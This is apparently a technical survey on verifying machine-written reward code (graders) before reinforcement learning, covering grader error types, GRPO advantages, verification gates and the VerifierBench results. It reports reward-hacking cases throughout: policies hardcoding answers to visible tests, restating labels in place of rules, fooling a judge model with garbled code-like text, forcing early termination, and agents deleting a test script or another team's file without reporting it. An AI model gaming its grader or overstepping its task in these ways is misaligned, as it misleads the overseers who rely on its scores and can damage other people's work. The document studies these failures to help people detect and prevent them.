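# Verifying machine-generated reward code before reinforcement learning

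## Reward code written by models, and what can be wrong with it

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For many tasks, a program supplies the score by comparing a final answer with an answer key, running submitted code against tests, or checking in a database whether a booking went through. Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

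The grader, which many papers call a verifier, is the program that does the scoring. Other code extracts the answer from the model's text, starts the tests, collects their results and turns them into a number. We use "reward code" for the grader and this surrounding code together, because a fault in any of these steps can change the score.

People still write the graders for most tasks by hand. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as too slow and costly for the many tasks that arrive from real-world use without a grader, and language models have begun to write graders instead. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists close to fifty systems that build training or test environments in code, most of them with a language model as the builder. The grader's verdict is the only signal in a learning loop of whether an attempt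 succeeded, so, according to *Veritas*, a loop with a flawed grader optimises the flaw.

### From a score to a training signal

The model in training is the policy, and one sampled attempt at a task is a rollout. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G rollouts for the same task, runs the grader on each, and computes an advantage for rollout i from its score r_i:

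A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a variant that subtracts the mean but leaves out the division.

If scores are pass-or-fail and a share p of the group passes, each passing rollout has advantage √((1−p)/p) and each failing one has −√(p/(1−p)). A single pass in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.65, while four passes in eight have an advantage of 1 each. A rare pass on a hard task therefore gets the largest advantage, whether the success was real or the grader made a mistake. If all the rollouts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

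### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A false negative is a correct output that the grader rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Which outputs count as correct depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

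Suppose every genuine attempt at a hard task fails, but one rollout in the group happens to hit a false positive. That rollout has the only positive advantage, so the update makes similar outputs more likely. The next batch contains more of them, and the process repeats. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the bug. Sampling many outputs and reinforcing those that pass searches for whatever passes, and a false positive is often easier to reach than a solution.

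A false negative occurs when the grader rejects a correct answer, for example because it cannot parse the answer's format. The answer then gets a negative advantage, and the policy drifts towards formats that the grader can parse. This wastes training, but the policy usually still ends up solving the task.

A policy cannot learn to exploit false positives that occur at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates these random errors, which don't depend on what the output contains, from systematic errors, which depend on the question and the output. A keyword, say, or a number close to the right one might trigger a systematic error. A false positive that depends on such a feature is an exploitable error if, as Gupta and Joshi add, the policy produces the feature often enough for training to reinforce it. A false-positive rate measured before training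 may therefore be a poor guide to the rate later on, because the rate depends on which wrong outputs the policy produces, and training changes those.

### What models now write

The simplest machine-written graders are for generated puzzles. A model writes one program that produces random instances of a puzzle and another that grades the answers, and the pair can produce as many tasks as needed. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, expanded 400 families of puzzles to 953 in two rounds, with 21,389 instances. Each of their puzzles has exactly one correct answer, so the grader only has to solve the puzzle and compare answers. Several independently written solvers vote on the correct answer, and agents that see only the text of the puzzle must reach it often enough.

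For coding tasks, the grader is a test suite. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the standard reward, which is 1 if the program produces the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. The suite must pass the reference solution, which comes with the task and is assumed to be correct, and fail plausible but wrong programs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) distinguishes between having a model write the tests directly and having it write a generator program that produces many inputs. With either method, a suite that checks too little lets faulty code pass.

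Agents that operate software often leave no answer to compare, so their graders look at what changed. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a model writes a Python function for each task that compares the database before and after the agent's work, and a second model interprets the result. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent rebuild 149 websites, databases included, and generated 7,400 tasks on them. One task asks for the name and monthly price of the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. The accompanying program queries the rebuilt site in order of price, finds Reed-Hill Apartments at the top, and supplies a check that the reply includes that name. If nothing else constrains the reply, an agent that recites every listing in the city passes as well. (Annotators judged 76% of a small sample of these graders correct.)

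DeepSeek has trained on tasks with model-written reward code. Its agent wrote 4,417 tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments, each task with a solution function and a verification function. The published example asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such an itinerary requires searching a very large number of combinations, but a short program can check one. However, the request sets different rules for hotels priced from 200 to 500 yuan and from 500 to 800 yuan, so the program must apply one rule or the other to a hotel at exactly 500. A verification function that applies the stricter rule will reject trips that a reasonable reader would allow, and looking for bugs in the code would not reveal the mistake.

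Robot control uses shaped rewards, which give many graded values during a task instead of one verdict at the end. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) treats Eureka as the standard case. In Eureka, a model writes the reward function, reads the training statistics and revises the function. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a similar loop with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A shaped reward has no correct verdict to compare it with, so the concepts of false positives and false negatives do not directly apply.

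When there is a correct verdict, writing the grader is harder for a model than doing the task. Yin, Chen and colleagues observe in *VerifierBench* (2026) that a solver needs only one valid solution, while a grader must accept every valid solution and reject all others. None of the 19 models they tested came close to doing this perfectly.

### ReSyn, from keyword to grader

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle pipeline in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The pipeline uses a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, throughout.

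The pipeline starts from about 100 one- or two-word keywords, such as "truth table" or "topological sort". A model proposed some of them after seeing sample problems from two reasoning benchmarks, and the researchers added others on algorithms and data structures by hand. The model writes eight environments for each keyword, roughly 800 in total. Each environment is a Python program with three main functions. The first draws random instances at a chosen difficulty, the second turns an instance into a question in English, and the third takes a response and returns 1 or 0.

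In one of these environments, each instance is a square grid of digits, and the task is to find the path with the smallest sum from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The grader finds the number between two answer tags, computes the true minimum by dynamic programming (building up the smallest sum for each cell from the cells before it) and compares the two. On the four-by-four grid that He and colleagues print, the minimum is 24. The grader checks only the sum, so a policy that guesses 24 earns the same reward as one that finds the path. Its search pattern, as printed, allows only digits between the tags, so a correct 24 with a space beside it scores 0.

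A model judge then reviews each environment in two stages. It first reads the code that poses the question and the code that grades the answer. The environment must be complete, get harder in a sensible way, and meet at least one of two criteria: the grader works without a stored reference answer, or the task is easy for a program but hard by hand. The judge then reads sample questions at each difficulty level and looks for missing information, ambiguity, and loopholes that would let a solver skip the reasoning. An environment that fails goes back to the model that wrote it with the judge's comments, and it is discarded if the revised version also fails.

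The last filter tests whether the model's solve rate falls as the difficulty setting rises. The model attempts the questions at five difficulty levels, the environment's own grader scores the attempts, and an environment passes if a one-sided Wald test finds a decline at the 5% significance level. This removes environments that are trivial or impossible at every difficulty. After all the filters, 418 environments remain, about half of those written, and they supply 16,000 training instances.

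Training on the surviving tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. But no stage runs a grader on an answer independently known to be right or wrong. The judge reads the grader's code, but its criteria are mostly about the design of the task, and it looks for loopholes in the wording of the questions. Although the difficulty filter runs the grader, it relies on the grader's own verdicts. This is enough to remove a grader that rejects everything, or one so lax that ordinary attempts pass at every level. The filter would miss a grader that scores ordinary attempts correctly but also wrongly accepts some odd output that Claude never submitted, because that grader produces the same falling curve as a perfect one.

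He and colleagues accept that some generated graders may give wrong rewards, but claim that a model makes fewer errors when it writes graders than when it writes solutions. Training with generated graders scored 75.2 on the same benchmark, compared with 68.8 when training rewarded matches with answers the model had reasoned out in words. When the model instead wrote code to compute the reference answers, and training rewarded matches with those, the score was 74.9. Most of the benefit may therefore come from executing code, and little from writing graders instead of solutions.

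### The reference-solution gate

Pipelines that store a reference solution with each task can run it through the grader and keep the task only if the solution scores 1. ReSyn does not have this check. In *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a command-line task's instruction, data files, solution, tests and container together, and the new task enters training only if its solution earns reward 1 under its tests. According to Li and colleagues, builders of tool-use environments do much the same by executing a known-good sequence of tool calls and comparing the final state.

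The gate runs the grader on the reference solution and drops the task if the grader rejects it. This catches graders that crash, look for the wrong file name or expect the wrong format. Because the gate tests only one output, it still passes a grader that accepts everything or one that accepts only the reference solution. Yin and colleagues use both as dummy graders that a decent set of test cases has to expose.

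Agreement between a solution and its verification function is even weaker evidence of correctness when one model writes both. In DeepSeek's pipeline, if the solution fails verification, the agent edits the solution or the verification function until the two agree. The final agreement doesn't show whether the agent repaired the solution or loosened the verification function. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes a later filter, which keeps a task only if at least one of 100 attempts passes. This should remove most impossible tasks, but an attempt that the verification function wrongly accepts also counts as a pass.

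Some pipelines also check that the reward code rejects an output known to be wrong. For repair tasks mined from GitHub, DeepSeek requires the correct patch to make at least one failing test pass without breaking any others, so some test must fail on the unrepaired code. Zhang and colleagues try to regenerate any grader that accepts the task's initial state, before an agent has done any work. Graders that pass such a check give no reward for doing nothing, but they may still reward incorrect work.

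### A route grader with one bug

A small example shows how little these checks may reveal. The task is to find the cheapest route from A to D in a graph with four one-way edges: A to B costs 2, B to D costs 3, A to C costs 4 and C to D costs 2. The reference solution is ABD, at a cost of 5. A grader for the task checks the start, the end and the cost:

```python
COST = {"AB": 2, "BD": 3, "AC": 4, "CD": 2}

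def grade(route):                     # for example "ABD"
    if route[0] != "A" or route[-1] != "D":
        return 0
    cost = sum(COST.get(a + b, 0) for a, b in zip(route, route[1:]))
    return 1 if cost <= 5 else 0
```

The bug is the 0 in `COST.get(a + b, 0)`. When a route uses an edge that is not in the table, the lookup returns 0, and the impossible step is free. Programmers often write such defaults to stop a program from crashing, and "at most 5" is a natural way to test for a minimum, so a reviewer could easily read past both. Five routes lead from A to D without repeating a node:

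| Route | Missing edge | Cost the grader computes | Grader's score | Right score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABD | none | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| ACD | none | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| AD | A to D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ABCD | B to C | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| ACBD | C to B | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The grader accepts the one correct route and two of the four wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 50% on this list. The reference-solution gate submits ABD, receives a score of 1 and approves the grader. Testing a do-nothing output, the route that stays at A, does not reveal the bug either, because the grader correctly rejects it. ReSyn's difficulty filter would probably miss the bug too, because a model that tries to solve the task makes more mistakes on larger graphs, so its solve rate falls as the filter requires.

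AD is the more serious of the two false positives. ABCD passes because of the particular costs in this graph, but the direct jump passes in every graph of this kind that lacks an edge from start to goal, and a policy can produce it without using the edges. In a group of eight rollouts with two ABD, one AD and five ACD, GRPO gives ABD and AD the same advantage, about 1.29, and ACD about −0.77. On a graph with forty nodes, where attempts to follow the edges nearly always fail, the jump could be the only rollout with a positive advantage. Training can also raise the false-positive rate. The grader accepts one of the six wrong rollouts in the group of eight, but it will accept nearly all wrong rollouts if AD becomes the policy's usual answer.

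*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) advises developers to fuzz a grader before training, by running it on large numbers of generated outputs, and to compare permissive versions with stricter ones. Software testing has well-established methods for this. Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and examines every disagreement. For example, a second route grader that rejects unknown edges would differ from this one on AD and ABCD. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for all of them, such as that no accepted route uses an edge missing from the table. Mutation testing introduces small faults into a program or solution, one at a time, and counts how many the tests detect. Dropping B from the reference solution, for example, gives AD, a fault that this grader misses.

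## Grader bugs that trained policies have exploited

Gupta and Joshi trace grader errors to four sources: wrong reference answers, faulty answer extraction, the checker or test suite itself, and access that lets a policy alter the grader. The third category is too broad for reviewing reward code because it includes overly loose tolerances, untested requirements, unwanted side effects and crashed tests, which are found by different checks.

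In training runs, policies have clearly exploited model judges and graders that check too little. The extraction and tolerance faults described here come from audits of grading code, not from observed exploits.

### Answer extraction

A grader for mathematics or puzzles first has to extract the final answer from the response. If the extraction code misses the answer or cuts it short, the grader compares the wrong text and gives a correct response a score of 0.

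Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. Changing only how the answer is extracted can move a model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

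Errors in answer extraction can also reward the policy wrongly. Code that searches the whole reply for the reference answer will accept a reply that lists every candidate. The check for the cheapest apartment in Columbus had this flaw.

A tester can check for both faults using only the reference answer. The grader must accept that answer in a dozen equivalent forms, such as with an extra space, a final full stop or a fraction in place of a decimal. It must also reject a list that contains the right answer along with several wrong ones.

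### Comparison and tolerance

The same audit found a grader that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand would behave this way. Such a tolerance is harmless for a measured length but wrong for a count, and tests that use only small numbers will miss the error. Submitting the reference plus one and minus one, at several orders of magnitude, would have exposed it.

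Free text can't be compared using a numerical tolerance, so many graders use a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) reports a training run in which the policy exploited such a grader. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which an agent operates the apps of a simulated smartphone, such as email, calendar and contacts. For each scenario, human annotators recorded the smallest set of write actions (actions that change something) needed to complete the task. The agent can take any number of read actions.

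The grader first checks that the agent called each writing tool the same number of times as the annotators did, then tries to match the actions one by one. A hard check compares fields that must match exactly, such as the ID of the email the agent is answering. For flexible fields, such as the body of a message, a soft check gives a judge model the task and both versions, and the model decides whether they are equivalent.

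Froger and colleagues used this grader as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the search tasks, the only expected write action is the message that gives the user the answer, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the soft check. The policy learned to fill that message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In the published example, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The judge accepted a message that starts as if to answer, but continues with long, convoluted template code containing nested conditions and never names a contact.

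The fix was another soft check, the same for every task, on the message's style. In follow-up experiments, it stopped this exploit and prevented further ones. Froger and colleagues do not report how often the exploit had succeeded before the fix.

They also test the grader directly, by altering the annotators' actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and they warn that such tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated. But messages with no answer are easy to anticipate, and testing the grader on a batch of them, some long and garbled, might well have caught this bug before training. Other judges have failed on far simpler text. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the two words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs.

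### Requirements left unchecked

A grader may compare outputs correctly but check too little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes what may be the earliest case in programming. GenProg, a system that repairs programs by simulated evolution, was given the task of sorting a list. It returned an empty list, which passed because the grader checked only that the output was in order. Checking that the output contained the same items as the input would have prevented this. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* warns of similar omissions in graders for code, such as running only the tests that the policy can see or treating printed output as proof that a program works.

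The best-documented case is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Each task describes a set of trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a short logical rule that explains the labels. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. "A train goes east if it has a red car" is a good answer. "Train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" restates the labels without explaining them, but a grader that tests only the labels accepts it because they are all correct.

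To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues grade each answer twice, first on the original task and then on a version that renames every train and car but keeps the colours and other attributes. The rule about red cars still works, but the list of labels fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. An answer that passes the original task and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The check relies on a metamorphic relation, which specifies how the verdict should behave when the input changes in a known way. Here the verdict should stay the same, and checking this doesn't require knowing the correct rule.

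They ran the test on 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, with one attempt per task. The hardest tier had 250 tasks:

| Model | Trained by RLVR | Hard tasks solved | Shortcuts on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 3% | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 |
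| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | no | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | presumably not | 1% | 0 |

Some models listed the labels openly. Others wrote something in the form of a rule, but its conditions named particular cars, so it worked as a list. Helff and colleagues suspect that pressure to conceal the shortcut led to this, but the models may just have been trying to meet the request for a rule. It is impossible to tell which from the outputs alone.

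The table doesn't fully support Helff and colleagues' conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained by RLVR. No model without such training took a shortcut, but neither did Olmo 3 32B, which had it, and OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT models. Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model on these tasks for about 500 steps, changing only the grader. One copy earned its reward from the original tasks and the other from the renamed ones.

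In the run with the original tasks, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original-task score kept climbing while the renamed-task score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run that used renamed tasks for its reward, the gap stayed near zero. The omission in the grader was therefore enough to produce the behaviour, at least in a small model on one kind of task.

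Renaming does not catch every empty answer. A rule can still list the eastbound trains one by one by giving each train's full set of features. Such a rule refers only to attributes, so it still passes after the renaming. Catching it would also require a limit on the rule's length.

### Frame conditions left unchecked

A frame condition requires that nothing changes beyond what the task asked for. Graders often omit it because the requested change is easy to test for, while the list of things that should stay the same has no obvious end.

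*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. An agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A grader that measured only free space would give this a high score.

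EvilGenie describes a milder case, which occurred five times. Google's Gemini agent solved a programming problem, passed the tests and then deleted the testing script. The deletion gained the agent nothing, but a reward that depends only on the submitted solution would not penalize it, so training on that reward would not discourage the behavior.

To catch such damage, the grader can copy the state before the attempt, compare it with the state afterwards, and reject every difference that the task does not allow. A tester can then add one unrelated change to a correct solution and confirm that the score drops to 0. Gaia2 uses a simpler check that counts tool calls, so one extra write action makes the count wrong. Because Gaia2 checks the actions as well as the result, it also distinguishes an agent that put an event in the wrong place and then corrected it from one that was right the first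 time. However, it rejects some valid solutions, such as sending the right text through the Messages app when the annotators used Chats.

### Status reporting and isolation

The test harness may treat the absence of a reported failure as a pass. But there may be no failure to report if the program stops before the tests finish, or if a test crashes or never starts. Helff and colleagues list forced early termination among the ways coding agents have obtained passing scores without a correct solution.

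A sound harness counts the tests that ran to the end and passed, and compares that count with the expected number. This can be tested with two dummy programs, one that exits immediately and one that crashes halfway through, which must both score 0.

Many training set-ups also record a failure when a response hits the length limit and leaves the grader no final answer to check. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalising such responses adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of the update helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

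If a policy can write to the tests, the harness or the stored score, it can change its grade without doing the task. The grader should therefore run in isolation, from a clean copy that no rollout can alter.

### Held-out tests and model judges as detectors

Checking for a suspected exploit requires a measurement outside the reward. Two common choices are tests that the agent never sees and a model that reads the solution. Gabor and colleagues compared them on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming tasks. They ran three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a template, a testing script and most of the test cases. The researchers held back 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem.

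Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, a possible sign of reward hacking. On review, seven had hacked the reward, mostly by hardcoding answers to the visible cases. Three more used heuristics that work on many inputs without solving the problem in general, and the remaining four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. The hidden tests also failed to catch three heuristics from Claude Code, which passed every test because the benchmark's cases covered the problem poorly.

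The judge models were given the problem and the final solution but not the tests. Human review confirmed reward hacking in 12 of 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 caught every hack and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no errors. Overall, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 hacks, both on problems with an incorrect test case. Code written to match an incorrect test looks like an ordinary mistake to a judge without access to the test.

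The judges' record probably overstates their accuracy. People fully reviewed only the submissions that a detector had flagged, and spot-checked a few of the rest. An exploit that got past every detector would have been counted as a legitimate solution, so "missed none" means only that the judges missed no exploit that another detector caught. Contest problems are also short and self-contained. Gabor and colleagues cite another study, *ImpossibleBench*, in which judges did substantially worse on repairs to real software repositories.

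Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One problem asks for a pair of integers. For the input 1, any pair whose second number is 1 is correct, but the tests accept only 20250126 and 1. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. On the other 145, their respective rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and zero. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large. It suggests that false negatives cause harm beyond wasted training, because exploits are the only outputs that can earn reward when honest solutions cannot pass.

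Hidden tests are practical for training because they cost little to run and persuasive text in a solution cannot change their results. A judge model, however, is better at finding heuristics that pass a thin test suite. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can automatically record whether an agent uses them, rather than relying on judges or human inspection to find every exploit. This gives reliable counts for the planted loopholes.

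### Current cheating rates

The agents in EvilGenie date from 2025. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers newer ones. Its reward-hacking test runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
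|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These estimates are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The definition of cheating is also broad, covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, as the agent did in the shared cache. Because these rates are for finished models on a fixed set of scenarios, an engineer cannot tell from them how often a policy would exploit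 a particular grader during training.

A low rate still matters because learning to cheat may affect a model's behavior beyond the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied that possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Helff and colleagues cite among their evidence on agents that manipulate tests. Faisal reports that Anthropic research published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misalignment.

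All these rates count only the exploits that somebody noticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a model to search agents' transcripts for cheating and treats the results as lower bounds, because the model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, says much the same of its own figures, which show what its current review tool detects. An exploit that nobody has thought of can go uncounted, and this is most likely when the output looks like good work.

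Observed rates also don't carry over to a new grader, or even to a new policy under the same grader. With Helff and colleagues' label-checking grader, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort and 84 at high effort. Olmo 3 32B took none, but its successor, which had a longer run of the same kind of training, took 13. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that accepted 32% of a weak model's incorrect outputs and 83% of a stronger model's.

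## How accurate model-written graders are

Policies exploited the graders in those training runs because the graders accepted incorrect work. Model-written graders more often make the opposite error of rejecting correct work. Yin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in VerifierBench, which tests the graders directly without training a policy on them.

### How VerifierBench tests a grader

Yin and colleagues give an agent the instruction and environment that a solver of the task would get, plus the format in which solutions will arrive. The agent has 90 minutes to write a grader, a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution. It may test its draft on solutions it makes up, but it never sees the reference solution. The researchers then freeze the grader and run it on hidden cases whose correct verdicts they know.

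The 222 tasks come from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95 of them, the grader checks which functions an agent called and with what arguments. In 80, it checks the agent's interaction with a simulated service, such as a bank or a shop, or the state that the interaction left behind. The other 47 ask for a patch to a real Python project. Together the tasks have 4,993 hidden cases:

- 222 reference solutions
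- 1,344 valid variants, which are different solutions that also meet every requirement
- 2,629 ordinary errors, such as half-finished work or one wrong value
- 798 attacks, which exploit a missing check, fake a sign of success or interfere with the grader

Yin and colleagues labelled each case from the task's requirements before running any grader on it. They started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 after an audit found bugs in the benchmarks' own graders.

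The score combines two percentages:

score = true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 100

The true-positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Both are averaged over tasks, so each task counts equally. A perfect grader scores 100. One that accepts everything scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and so does one that rejects everything. A grader that rejects everything would score 69% on plain accuracy, because 69% of the cases are wrong solutions. A crash or timeout earns no credit, so scores can fall below zero.

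### Scores for 19 models

Yin and colleagues ran all 19 models in the same agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The table lists eight of the models.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Attacks accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
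| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 10.1% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

All 19 models wrote graders that were worse at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. Depending on the model, the graders accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong ones. Even the best model's graders did not pass about a third of the correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra's graders gave an explicit FAIL to 98% of the correct solutions they did not pass, so crashes explain almost none of these errors.

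The averages hide large differences between kinds of task:

| What the grader checks | Correct solutions accepted, mean of 19 models | Wrong solutions rejected, mean | Best score | Attacks accepted, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 | 1.8% to 31.1% |
| State of a service | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 | 0.0% to 10.5% |
| Code patches | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 | 0.0% to 2.1% |

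Graders for function-call tasks are fairly accurate, but most successful attacks also occur on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's graders accepted 31.1% of attacks on function-call tasks and 0.5% on state tasks. On state tasks, every model's graders accepted fewer than half of the correct solutions.

The agent framework can affect the score as much as the model does. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the highest of any combination, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex. The reasoning settings also differed between frameworks, so the cause is unclear. In a separate comparison, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high raised its score by 0.5 points in one framework and lowered it by 1.3 in another. Each model wrote only one grader per task for the ranking, and Yin and colleagues ran no significance tests, so gaps of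 a point or two mean little.

### Graders that reject everything

Most false rejections come from graders that return FAIL on every case, whether the solution is right or wrong. These graders produced between 93.3% and 95.5% of the false rejections in four extra runs with GPT-6 Astra, and between 87.9% and 96.0% in earlier records covering nine models. In one of the four runs, 123 of the 222 graders accepted every correct solution, 76 accepted none, and 23 accepted some. Nearly all of the 76 returned FAIL on every case.

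A grader that rejects everything stops every attack, so it looks excellent to a developer who tests it only with attacks. On the patch tasks, GPT-5.1's graders accepted no attacks and no correct patches. Seventeen of the 19 models wrote graders that accepted 0.0% of attacks on those tasks, but the models' scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

A grader that fails every rollout during training only wastes computation. But a grader that returned FAIL on about twenty hidden cases may still accept an output that nobody tested, and that output would then be the only one to earn a reward.

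### The query missing from the allowlist

One banking task asks an agent to submit a card application and record a closure reason. GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote a grader with a list of permitted tools, meant to catch unrelated changes to the customer's records. The list left out a read-only query that looks up the customer's past disputes, although the task's public tool list includes it. The grader treated the query as an "Unrelated or unsupported mutation" and failed all nine correct solutions without running them.

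The agent had tested its grader on a solution it believed to be correct, but that solution did not use the dispute query, so the test could not have exposed the gap. The test returned FAIL because the agent had used up its 20 permitted runs of the environment and the grader could no longer replay the solution. The agent submitted the grader without ever having seen it accept a solution, and acknowledged in its final message that it had not finished checking a correct one.

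A model-written grader can pass the model's own tests and still reject correct patches. For a bug in the web framework Django, GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader that rejects any patch to a file named `__init__.py`. All four correct patches in the hidden cases edit an ordinary source file with that name, so the grader rejects them all. The model's tests didn't reveal the problem because its own test patch edited `query.py`. That patch passed, and a wrong patch and an empty one failed.

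Testing the grader on a correct solution that differs in some way the task allows would expose the invented rule. More patches to `query.py` would not have helped, because they never trigger the rule. Wrong patches don't help either, because a wrong patch may break both a real requirement and the invented rule, and the FAIL looks right whichever one caused it. Removing the rule need not make the grader less safe. In Claude Code, the same model wrote a grader that protected only the test files, and that grader accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones.

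Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty graders in this way. In eight, the agent's tests passed but used only solutions that the invented rule allowed. In the other eight, no correct solution passed during testing. They chose these graders to explain failures, so the even split does not show how common each problem is. They recommend tracing every condition in a grader to the task's instructions and reserving some runs for the final version, but they have not tested whether this works.

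### Code, a model judge, or both

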